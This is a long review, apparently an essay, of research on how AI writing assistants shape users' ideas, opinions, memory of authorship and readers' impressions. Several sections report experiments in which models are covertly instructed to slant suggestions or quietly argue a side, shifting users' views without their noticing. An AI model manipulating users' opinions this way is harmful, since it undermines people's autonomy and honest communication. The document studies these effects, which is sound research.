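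Because an example in a draft is an idea rather than a number, the closer research is on fixation. In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave designers a problem, either with or without an example solution. The two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the designs of those who had seen the example resembled it more. Fourie's *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a 2026 working paper on AI and scholarly writing, reports that engineers even copied flaws the researchers had explicitly warned them about. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which people unknowingly borrowed from examples after being told not to. So a user who tries to ignore the assistant's eviction story may still write something much like it.

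*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with generative AI. In May 2023, 60 people sketched as many chatbot characters as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could use Google's image search and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney. Sketches by people in either tool group shared more features with the example than sketches by people working alone. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated increase was 0.32 for Midjourney (interval 0.11 to 0.54) and 0.27 for image search (0.05 to 0.48). These intervals overlap so much that the study can't really show that AI was worse than search.

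The example that people copied came from the researchers' brief, not from the tools. People copied it partly because they wrote prompts with it in mind and received related images. Something similar can happen with text, because language models are also subject to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which numbers in a prompt shifted models' estimates even when the numbers carried no information about the answer. The strength of such effects is hard to establish. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports tests of 2,430 combinations of model, wording and method, which show how a researcher's choices can lead to different conclusions about anchoring.

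A writer and a model can anchor each other. If a user mentions a landlord in passing, the assistant may offer an eviction as an example, the user may write another sentence about tenants, and the next suggestion will have two mentions to build on. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a related two-step process. The model produces mostly typical ideas, and once a person has read them, they come to mind so readily that they block ideas the person would otherwise have had. Each text can still look good on its own. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories benefited individually but varied less as a group.

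### When a good answer ends the work too soon

In *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, Wang (2026) argues that writers can lose something even when a suggestion is correct and they fully understand it. Anchoring and fixation, by contrast, suggest that the danger lies in poor or unrepresentative suggestions. Wang's argument is philosophical and rests on an invented case.

An author has written that a proposed mechanism explains why an outcome keeps recurring. Her evidence shows only that it recurs, so she needs to weaken the sentence. To say what the mechanism would explain if it were real, she goes back to a group of notes headed "persistence through change". She had grouped the reports because they seemed to describe one phenomenon, but now she can't say what they share. In some, the outcome stayed the same after the procedure changed, while in another the process continued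 but the outcome changed.

Before she has sorted this out, she asks a language model to revise the sentence. The model changes it to say that the outcome recurred under the reported conditions and that this does not establish the mechanism. She checks the revision, sees that it is right and accepts it. The next step of her argument depends only on the observation, so she can carry on.

If she had kept working on the notes, she might have realised that a process continuing is different from an outcome recurring. She might then have wondered whether the process adjusts to new procedures and so keeps the outcome stable. This idea would have made the awkward report important, because the report could show where the adjustment fails. She would have had a more ambitious explanation and a stricter test for it. Instead, she asks the model to find other procedures under which the outcome recurred.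 That request excludes the awkward report, which contains no recurrence, and every later answer builds on the claim she accepted.

Wang calls this early epistemic settlement. The writer stops because she has found what she was looking for. Going back would take time, and she can't judge whether it would be worthwhile because she hasn't had the better idea yet, even if she remembers exactly where she left off.

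The same could happen with the example that best suited the holiday-let argument, the street committee that collapsed because residents didn't stay long enough. A user trying to think of a case alone might have remembered a house whose student tenants all leave every June. That house weakens ties between neighbours about as much as a holiday flat does, so the user would then have had to ask whether the complaint was about tourists or turnover. The letter might have proposed longer tenancies instead. If the assistant supplies the committee first, the user has a fitting example and no reason to think of the students.

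Measuring how often this happens would be hard, because an argument that nobody formed leaves no record. Wang proposes following one difficulty through a writer's drafts and conversations with the model to see whether the writer ever returns to it. Researchers would also need to follow writers who faced the same difficulty without help, since many of them would presumably settle for the cautious sentence too.

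### Don't teachers and books do the same?

A book or a teacher can also give a student an answer before the student has found one. Wang replies that a book is organized around its author's own questions, so a reader has to work out how it applies to the draft and may find something unexpected while doing so. A writer using a template does similar work, because they must still fit their material into it. A model's answer is made for the draft, so the writer may not have to do that work.

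This seems right about settlement but less so about fixation. In Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' experiment, ordinary image search also made people copy the example more, and Jansson and Smith produced fixation just by including an example design in the brief.

Teachers are harder to distinguish from models, and Wang accepts that a teacher could offer exactly the same sentence. But a model is available for every difficulty, and each accepted answer becomes part of the draft that shapes the next one. Fourie similarly notes that ghostwriters, and secretaries who could compose a letter from brief instructions, did what models now do, but few people could afford them. The difference is one of degree, though it is large. A student who sees a supervisor once a week spends the other days with unsolved problems, while a student with a model can have each problem solved within a minute. A good teacher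 may also notice that the student is close to an idea and hold back the answer.

There is a stronger objection to Wang, which is that writers have limited time. The hours that the author saves on one sentence could go into a more promising problem. Fourie gives a simple calculation. If an author has B hours, and each new version of the argument takes c_v hours to produce and c_s hours to check, she can examine

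n = B / (c_v + c_s)

versions. With 40 hours, seven to produce a version and one to check it, she can examine five. If a model cuts production to one hour, she can examine 20. She may find a better argument among those 20 than she would have found by struggling with her notes.

The calculation treats the versions as independent, but Fourie acknowledges that versions from one model resemble each other. Twenty drafts may contain only a few different arguments, just as 20 metaphors for time from one model would mostly compare it to a river. Fourie also expects the first generated draft to distort the choice, because the author will tend to compare later versions with it, and it will stay in place unless she makes the effort to replace it. Nobody has yet tested either effect on scholars.

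How much is lost probably also depends on the writer. Fourie cites evidence that true beginners often learn more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while people with some preparation may benefit from struggling first. Wang's author has a set of notes and knows enough to notice that she hasn't yet worked out how they fit together. Someone writing their first letter to the council might make no progress alone, and a supplied example could start them thinking.

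### What active writers do differently

In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) looked at what writers themselves do. They asked 29 college students to write two reflective essays each, on topics such as climate change and gun violence, using only data charts as source material. Pressing the tab key brought up four possible next sentences in one essay and four tutor-style questions in the other. Both assistants used GPT-3. The researchers interviewed the students and tracked how quickly the meaning of each text expanded, as a rough measure of new ideas.

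They had expected the questions to help and the sentences to hinder. The questions did help somewhat, but how actively the students thought mattered much more. The most new ideas came from sessions in which the student and assistant built on each other's ideas, followed closely by sessions in which students worked mainly from their own. Sessions in which the assistant supplied most of the new ideas produced the fewest. Two students used the tutor as a sentence generator again by requesting many questions at once, sorting them by topic and editing them into prose.

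Students who echoed the assistant for long stretches tended to produce few new ideas. One student who had built an entire essay this way finally read it during the interview and laughed, "This doesn't make any sense!" Polishing sentences too early also went with few new ideas. At the start of a session the assistant had little except the task and the data to work from, so its suggestions were bland, and some students edited them at length without ever forming an opinion. The productive sessions often included moments when students changed the subject themselves, which gave the assistant something more specific to respond to. One student described this as having "baited the AI".

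The advice to write actively is sensible, but the study can't show how much it would help. The researchers didn't assign students to write actively, and students who already had ideas would find it easier to change the subject. The researchers also grouped sessions partly by where the new ideas came from, which is partly tied to how many there were.

One student received an awkward suggestion that cities should create efficient road networks. The student asked what it meant instead of accepting or rejecting it, then researched how city planning affects the climate and took the essay in that direction. Umarova and colleagues count this as a success, and the student clearly learned something. In Bhat and colleagues' terms, the suggestion also determined what the writer thought about next. The text covered more ground, but that doesn't show whether writing about roads helped the student make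 their original argument.

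## How writing with a slanted assistant changes opinions

Suggestions that change what people write about might also change what they believe. Two studies have tested this with inline suggestions from slanted assistants, and others have tested chatbots, including ordinary ones with no instructions to persuade. None varied the illustrative examples separately from the rest of the assistant's text.

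### The first experiment

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 with an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 with one that argued it is bad. Bhat and colleagues later analysed the logs from this experiment. In early trials, the GPT-3 assistant drifted towards the writer's side when the writer argued strongly, so the researchers inserted one hidden instruction before the draft and another just before its latest sentence. In a sample they checked, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side.

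A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People writing alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds of a favourable sentence by 2.04, and the critical one multiplied the odds of a critical sentence by 2.0. These ratios would raise the 28% to about 44% and the 38% to about 55%.

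Some of the shift in people's posts was due to convenience, since people paid for a short task have a reason to accept whatever the assistant suggests. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). But those of people who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20, and across both assistants, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

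In a later survey of all participants, 35% of the people who had written alone said social media was good for society overall, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, while the posts shifted by about 0.5. A post written with a slanted assistant is therefore a poor measure of how far its writer's opinion has moved.

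Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair without that information. At the end, they asked people what they had believed before the task, and the assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered their earlier view as closer to the assistant's than it had been.

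### More topics and a measure of earlier opinions

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In both, the opinions participants gave after writing had moved towards the assistant's side.

Dolan (2026) describes the two designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without its help. The final survey also asked about unrelated issues, to hide the purpose of the study.

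In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the topic. This time the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. People who used the assistant moved towards its side, and the control group did not move.

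According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who did not, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). That could move someone almost halfway from "not sure" to the next answer.

Dolan reports that in the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. However, people who reject every argument for testing are probably more opposed to it than average, which would tend to hide a shift towards testing. People can also take in suggestions without accepting them. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, writers who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote about its topic anyway.

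Most participants didn't recognise the slant. Science News reports that about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues that used the same phrase, only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. But the question combines two judgments. Someone who noticed that every suggestion favoured testing could still agree because each one seemed reasonable, so these answers probably overstate how many people missed the slant.

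### Why the fixed list matters

Good arguments that people hadn't considered don't seem to fully explain why the suggestions changed opinions. If they did, reading a list of the arguments should work as well as writing with the assistant, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the list had less effect. An earlier version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, similarly concludes that information doesn't fully explain the influence.

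The comparison doesn't identify the remaining cause. Writers can skim a list in seconds, but suggestions keep interrupting them and respond to what they have just typed. The list also came before the writing, while the suggestions came during it. To separate these differences from the effect of accepting text, researchers could show the same suggestions at the same moments in a panel beside the draft, with no way to accept them. If opinions shifted just as much, attention and timing would be enough to explain the gap, and accepting text would matter little.

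Williams-Ceci and colleagues favour self-persuasion, the idea that people come to believe something partly because they have written it. Williams-Ceci described three versions of this idea to Dolan and said the experiments were not designed to tell them apart.

One explanation is cognitive dissonance. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises the psychologist Leon Festinger's original theory, in which people feel discomfort when two related thoughts conflict and are motivated to reduce that discomfort. A user who has no objection to holiday lets but has just written that they ruin streets could reduce the discomfort by coming to believe what they wrote.

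Psychologists often study this by asking people to write against their own views. In one experiment, *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, people who opposed a four-year bachelor's degree (averaging 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 9) wrote an essay in favour of it. The researchers created dissonance by letting them choose whether to write it. People writing with an assistant have the same freedom, because they can refuse any suggestion. But *Vicarious Dissonance* notes that researchers still debate which conditions dissonance requires. Many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed had also accepted sentences that didn't conflict with their views.

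In the second version, self-perception, people with no settled view infer what they think from what they have written, much as an observer would. In the third, biased scanning, writing brings one side's considerations to mind, and people are still thinking of them when they take the survey.

Of the three versions, dissonance should move people most when they write against their own opinion, and self-perception when they have no firm opinion. Biased scanning could also affect people who accept none of the assistant's suggestions, if they think about what they read, so it fits the 30% best. The other two could explain that group only if its members had made similar points in their own words.

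Jakesch and colleagues also found that posts written with an assistant already differed from the control group's in the first sentence, and that the gap did not grow as the writing went on. They take this as evidence against gradual persuasion by argument. The evidence is fairly weak, because the assistant was slanted from the start and its words could appear in the first sentence before the writer had changed their mind.

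### Were participants just being helpful?

People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who notices that the assistant keeps praising standardised tests might praise them too. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. They also avoided asking the main opinion question directly after the writing task.

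The second study provides better evidence. A list of arguments in favor of testing makes it at least as easy to guess what the researchers might want as a series of suggestions does, yet the list had less effect. A demand effect may still account for part of the half-point shift, but it doesn't easily explain why the assistant shifted opinions more than the list did.

### Warnings failed here but worked in chat

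In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a very different result with chatbots. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model set up to change their minds. Some of them first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the notice, opinions moved an average of 8.42 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The notice reduced that movement by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8%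 to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing political party made it 28% less successful at correcting people's beliefs.

Perhaps people find a chatbot easier to resist because its arguments clearly come from someone else, while a suggestion that a writer has accepted and reworded looks like the writer's own sentence. The chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments also nearly always argued against the person's stated view, so anyone who had read the warning knew what to be suspicious of. The side the writing assistant took depended on the topic, so it must often have agreed with the writer, who then had little reason to object.

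The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Orchinik and Rand's warning removed only about two points out of 100, and their first experiment alone had 1,992 participants. The co-writing experiment could have missed a modest benefit because its 1,097 participants were spread over four topics and several conditions. It is good evidence that a warning may not be enough, but weaker evidence that warnings do nothing.

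### Models that nobody told to persuade

Slanted assistants show how writing with a model could change users' opinions, but most users write with models that nobody has told to take a side. Even so, these models often favor one side when they give advice.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models pull users towards the models' own positions. They first measured the positions of 43 models on policy questions, then chose some of the most liberal and most conservative ones on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. A total of 1,523 Americans said whether they supported or opposed one proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Some models had instructions to argue a side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

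The natural conversations moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.82 to 1.17, and the upper end corresponds to about 1.4 points by the study's conversion. Telling a model to argue a side added 10.6 points.

This null result may be due more to how little slant the models showed than to people resisting it. Only 50% of the natural conversations ended on the side that the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60% of the instructed ones. A model's answer to a survey question seems to have had little bearing on what it argued in a chat.

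*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that ordinary models change people's minds. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, but views moved significantly more than in the control group.

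The two results are compatible because Hewitt and colleagues counted changes of opinion in any direction, while Aldahoul and colleagues counted only changes towards the side that a model had favoured in testing. If one person became more supportive of a carbon target and another became less supportive, the first study would count two changes, but in the second they would cancel out.

Some of the change in opinion may also be healthy. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average changes with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. The chats and the polls tended to shift opinions in the same direction, but only the polls brought participants' opinions closer together. The researchers suspect that users hear what they want to hear more often from a model than they would from a person with opposing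 views.

An ordinary assistant can therefore influence users' opinions without consistently pushing them towards one side. When someone is drafting a letter, the direction of that influence may depend mostly on what they have already written.

### How long a shift lasts

Neither co-writing study followed up with its participants weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in participants' opinions was probably temporary, but pointed out that people use real assistants repeatedly, so small effects might add up.

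The best evidence on both points comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. In one week they paid everyone to discuss social media with it, after randomly instructing it to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original. Both estimates are imprecise, but some of the effect had clearly lasted. The conversation was assigned, covered the same subject as the 2023 experiment, and involved no co-writing.

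In the main experiment, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The effect of the quiet arguments didn't grow from week to week. The subject came up more often for people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for it, but their opinions didn't move further than other people's.

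These results make it less likely that small nudges build up into large changes of opinion, but participants saw very little slanted text. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the slanted chatbot never encountered the topic. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation. Velez and colleagues had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas an assistant helping with a letter about holiday lets deals with its subject from the first request. Nobody has studied people who write about the same issue every week, who would see far more slant than these participants did.

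### What this implies for examples

In the two co-writing studies, the assistant's supporting text changed along with the side it took. Science News describes one case in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That suggestion gives a claim and a reason but no example. Other suggestions may have included examples, but the results can't show how much those examples contributed to the change in opinions.

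The studies also mostly concern users changing sides, which is the less common problem because an assistant asked for an example will usually support the user's side. A user's reason for limiting holiday lets could change from lost neighbours to evictions without changing their answer to "Should the city limit holiday lets?"

The findings still give some reason to expect such a change. Slanted suggestions moved opinions even among people who accepted none of them, so a user who deletes the eviction story may still be influenced by it. And if people infer their views from what they have written, a user who keeps the story could conclude that evictions were their concern all along. Both predictions, however, apply results about which side people take to the reasons they hold, and a reason someone has just typed may be harder to change than an opinion they had never settled.

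To test this, researchers could recruit people who already favour limits because of lost neighbours and randomly show them the example of the eviction, the noisy parties or the collapsed street committee, or no example. Once the participants had written their letters, the researchers would ask why they wanted limits and which policy they preferred, then ask again a few weeks later. All four groups might still rate their support for limits at 4 out of 5, but one might now want stronger tenancy law and another fines for noise.

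## Who is credited with an idea the assistant supplied

A user who now wants stronger tenancy law because of an assistant's eviction story may not remember that the assistant supplied the story. Readers may also credit the user with the story, because they see only the user's name on the letter.

### How people work out where an idea came from

A user can recall the eviction story accurately and still be wrong about who suggested it. According to the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, people infer where an idea came from using the traces the experience left in memory. Remembering a voice suggests that somebody else had the idea, while remembering the effort of thinking it up suggests that it was their own. When the traces aren't distinctive, people rely on weaker cues, such as how familiar the idea feels.

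When people have worked on an idea that somebody else gave them, remembering that effort misleads them about whose idea it was. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students take turns thinking of new uses for objects such as a brick. Right afterwards, the students pictured some of the group's ideas, wrote down three ways to improve others, and did not return to the rest. A week later, they tried to list only the ideas they had come up with themselves.

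The 27 students listed ideas as their own, but 15.6% of the listed ideas that they had not returned to were someone else's. The rate was the same for ideas they had pictured, but about 36% for ideas they had improved. In a second experiment, 29 students suggested ways to improve their university and city. The rates were 27% for ideas they had not returned to, 22% for ideas they had pictured and 41% for ideas they had improved.

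Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as having one, so it leaves similar traces in memory. Students claimed other people's ideas about equally often whether they had improved them for their own use or for an older person's, so personal relevance doesn't seem to be the cause. In Perfect and Stark's earlier experiments, picturing an idea that someone else had already improved didn't increase the errors, which suggests extra detail isn't the cause either. The effect also persisted when the researchers offered money for avoiding mistakes.

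Bhat and colleagues' interviews showed that writers often improve an assistant's suggestions in much the same way. Someone who pastes in the eviction story unchanged will mainly remember reading it, but someone who moves it to their own street and gives the tenant a dog will also remember composing it. Rewriting a borrowed example is usually a good idea because it makes the writer think about whether the example fits, but it probably also makes the example's origin harder to remember.

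### The AI memory gap

The ideas in those experiments came from other people. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether something similar happens with a chatbot. They gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants came up with five short ideas of a few words, then wrote a sentence about each idea. The researchers had them use a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, in every combination, and work alone on the rest.

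About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and did the same for the wording. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
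| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row most closely matches a user who takes an assistant's example and writes it up in their own words. In about 62% of these cases, people said they had come up with the idea themselves. They couldn't have typed it in, because in the AI condition the software only let them paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it. Their confidence also didn't indicate whether they were right.

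Zindulka and colleagues conclude that working either with AI throughout or without it throughout helps people remember sources. But participants were shown only the sentences again, not the original ideas, so some may have recognised a sentence as theirs and assumed that the idea behind it was too. That assumption is correct whenever the idea and the sentence have the same source, even if the person remembers the idea poorly. It can't be the whole explanation, because someone who relied on it completely would have been right about the idea only about 20% of the time in the two mixed conditions, and participants did better than that, especially with ideas they had thought of alone.

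People also made the opposite mistake. When they had thought of the idea but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, they credited the idea to AI 36% of the time. A user may therefore stop thinking of a reason as their own after the assistant rewords it. That could make them more willing to give it up when the assistant offers a different one, although the study didn't test this.

People remembered the source of an estimated 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences, based on a statistical model that separates memory from guessing. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and AI with sentences. The experiment used short solutions to practical problems, and participants couldn't check their chat history, which real users often can. But a user who is sure that an example was their own has no reason to check.

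### Ownership and the name on the text

People also leave AI uncredited when they know it wrote the text. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues studied this with GPT-3, before journals had begun to publish rules on crediting AI. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York, one by writing it themselves and three with different amounts of help from the model. They tended to say that the AI-assisted postcards belonged to the AI. But when they published the postcards on a website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field at each level of help.

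In the second study, 96 people chose an author from a menu that included AI, and 74% selected AI. Many of the omissions in the first study may therefore have been due to the blank field, which didn't prompt anyone to think of AI as a possible author. A letter to the council has no such menu either. Some people left AI out on principle, comparing it to Word or arguing that it only expresses what its user wants to say. That argument is weaker when the assistant has supplied the reason as well as the words.

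*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) treats psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of the law, as a practical problem for designers of writing tools. People who feel less attached to a text may also feel less responsible for it. In the two studies above, Draxler and colleagues' participants knew what the AI had done and signed anyway, while many of Zindulka and colleagues' participants would have failed to credit it even if they had wanted to.

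More recent work suggests that people also misjudge the AI's share of the work while they can still consult the conversation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace who introduced each goal and requirement in 638 real conversations. The AI made only 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped goals, but its share was larger for specific requirements than for the overall aim. An illustrative example is this kind of specific detail, as when a user decides to argue for limits on holiday lets and the assistant chooses a tenant's case to illustrate the argument.

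The method also counts indirect influence, such as when the assistant proposes an analogy and the user develops it. Ten people saw an analysis of their own conversations, and their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample was small and there was no independent record of who had contributed what, so some of that shift may reflect trust in the tool. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that even an accurate record can't settle who is responsible if a judgment influenced by AI causes harm.

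### Defending a choice one did not make

People take days or weeks to forget whose idea an example was, but they can lose track of their own position within minutes. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose, then ask them to explain the choice. Many people don't notice and give reasons for something they never picked.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed moral statements that people had already rated. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. Some of the statements were printed on a strip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck there and exposed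 new versions of those statements, two of which had the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

The researchers then asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants noticed 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals on current issues, even counting people who only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their earlier view. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had chosen the end of the scale.

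Studies of political opinions found similar results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's survey answers during a Swedish general election so that the answers placed them in the opposing political camp. People detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and their voting intentions shifted afterwards. However, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Among participants who missed both changes to their answers, 60% were less confident about the altered answers than about the unaltered ones, so some may have sensed a problem without identifying it.

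In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about their own answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. The study suggests that people infer their reasons from the answers they think they gave. A writer might similarly infer an opinion from a sentence they have accepted.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to texts written by AI. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. After four of each person's choices, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked why they chose it. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as a morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer itself as a planet. Some explanations matched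 the original choice, which suggests that people remembered something about it without realising the text had changed.

These experiments don't show how often people would miss a changed reason in their own argument. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar texts they had no stake in, and they couldn't look back at both answers. Someone who has just written a paragraph about lost neighbours knows it much better and expects changes when an assistant returns a new version, which should make a changed reason easier to notice. But the Swedish participants had to read aloud a statement that contradicted their view, while a user can skim an edited paragraph and see that it still supports limits on holiday lets. A new reason for the same conclusion is a subtler change than a reversed opinion, so it is probably easier to miss.

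In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, a grammar edit reversed a student's premise about self-driving cars. This case is closer to the Swedish reversals. The student never had to approve the edit, so we don't know whether they would have caught it.

### What readers infer about the writer

The user may remember how the letter came about, but a reader has only the text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones, which they labelled human about as often as AI. So a councillor will often assume that the user chose every word and example.

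*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured what readers conclude from such text. In the study, 1,501 British writers each considered three political proposals, and for each one they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

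The main comparison left out cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers presumably wouldn't have sent the AI version. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, as well as friendlier, more optimistic and a little less angry. Ratings of how informative the writing was changed the most, rising by 23.4 points. The odds that readers placed the writer in a higher category were also 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income.

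Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They needed this comparison because an unaided paragraph can also give a false impression, so a difference between the aided and unaided versions doesn't show which is more accurate. AI assistance still changed readers' impressions when the model had the writer's full paragraph, but less than when it had only a rating or a list.

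Writers still preferred the AI version outright in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They edited the AI version 23% of the time, usually lightly. Convenience doesn't explain the preference well, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

For the versions based on a rating, the model received only the proposal and a number, so it had to supply all the reasons itself. The writers had just listed their own reasons, yet they preferred the model's paragraph more than half the time and edited it in fewer than 30% of cases. Perhaps the model often supplied the same reasons, since the arguments on familiar political questions are well known. The study measured how readers saw the writer's position and character but didn't compare the reasons in the two paragraphs, so it can't show how many writers endorsed an argument they hadn't made.

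In later experiments, readers trusted and agreed with AI-assisted writers more. Given 20 pence to share with a paragraph's writer, they gave 1.56 pence more when AI had helped. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions most and 0.58 pence where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues attribute the extra trust to AI's distortion of readers' impressions. However, they selected these paragraphs by how differently readers had rated the AI-assisted version and the writer's own, and AI tended to change impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Part of the gap may therefore arise simply because readers trust the writers of better paragraphs more.

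### Did the writers know what they were accepting?

Someone might reply that writers understand the trade and are entitled to make it. People have always let editors make them sound better. When asked why they preferred the AI version, writers said in 52% of cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance was 80.8 for AI making their writing seem clearer, but only 35.0 for AI making their politics seem more extreme.

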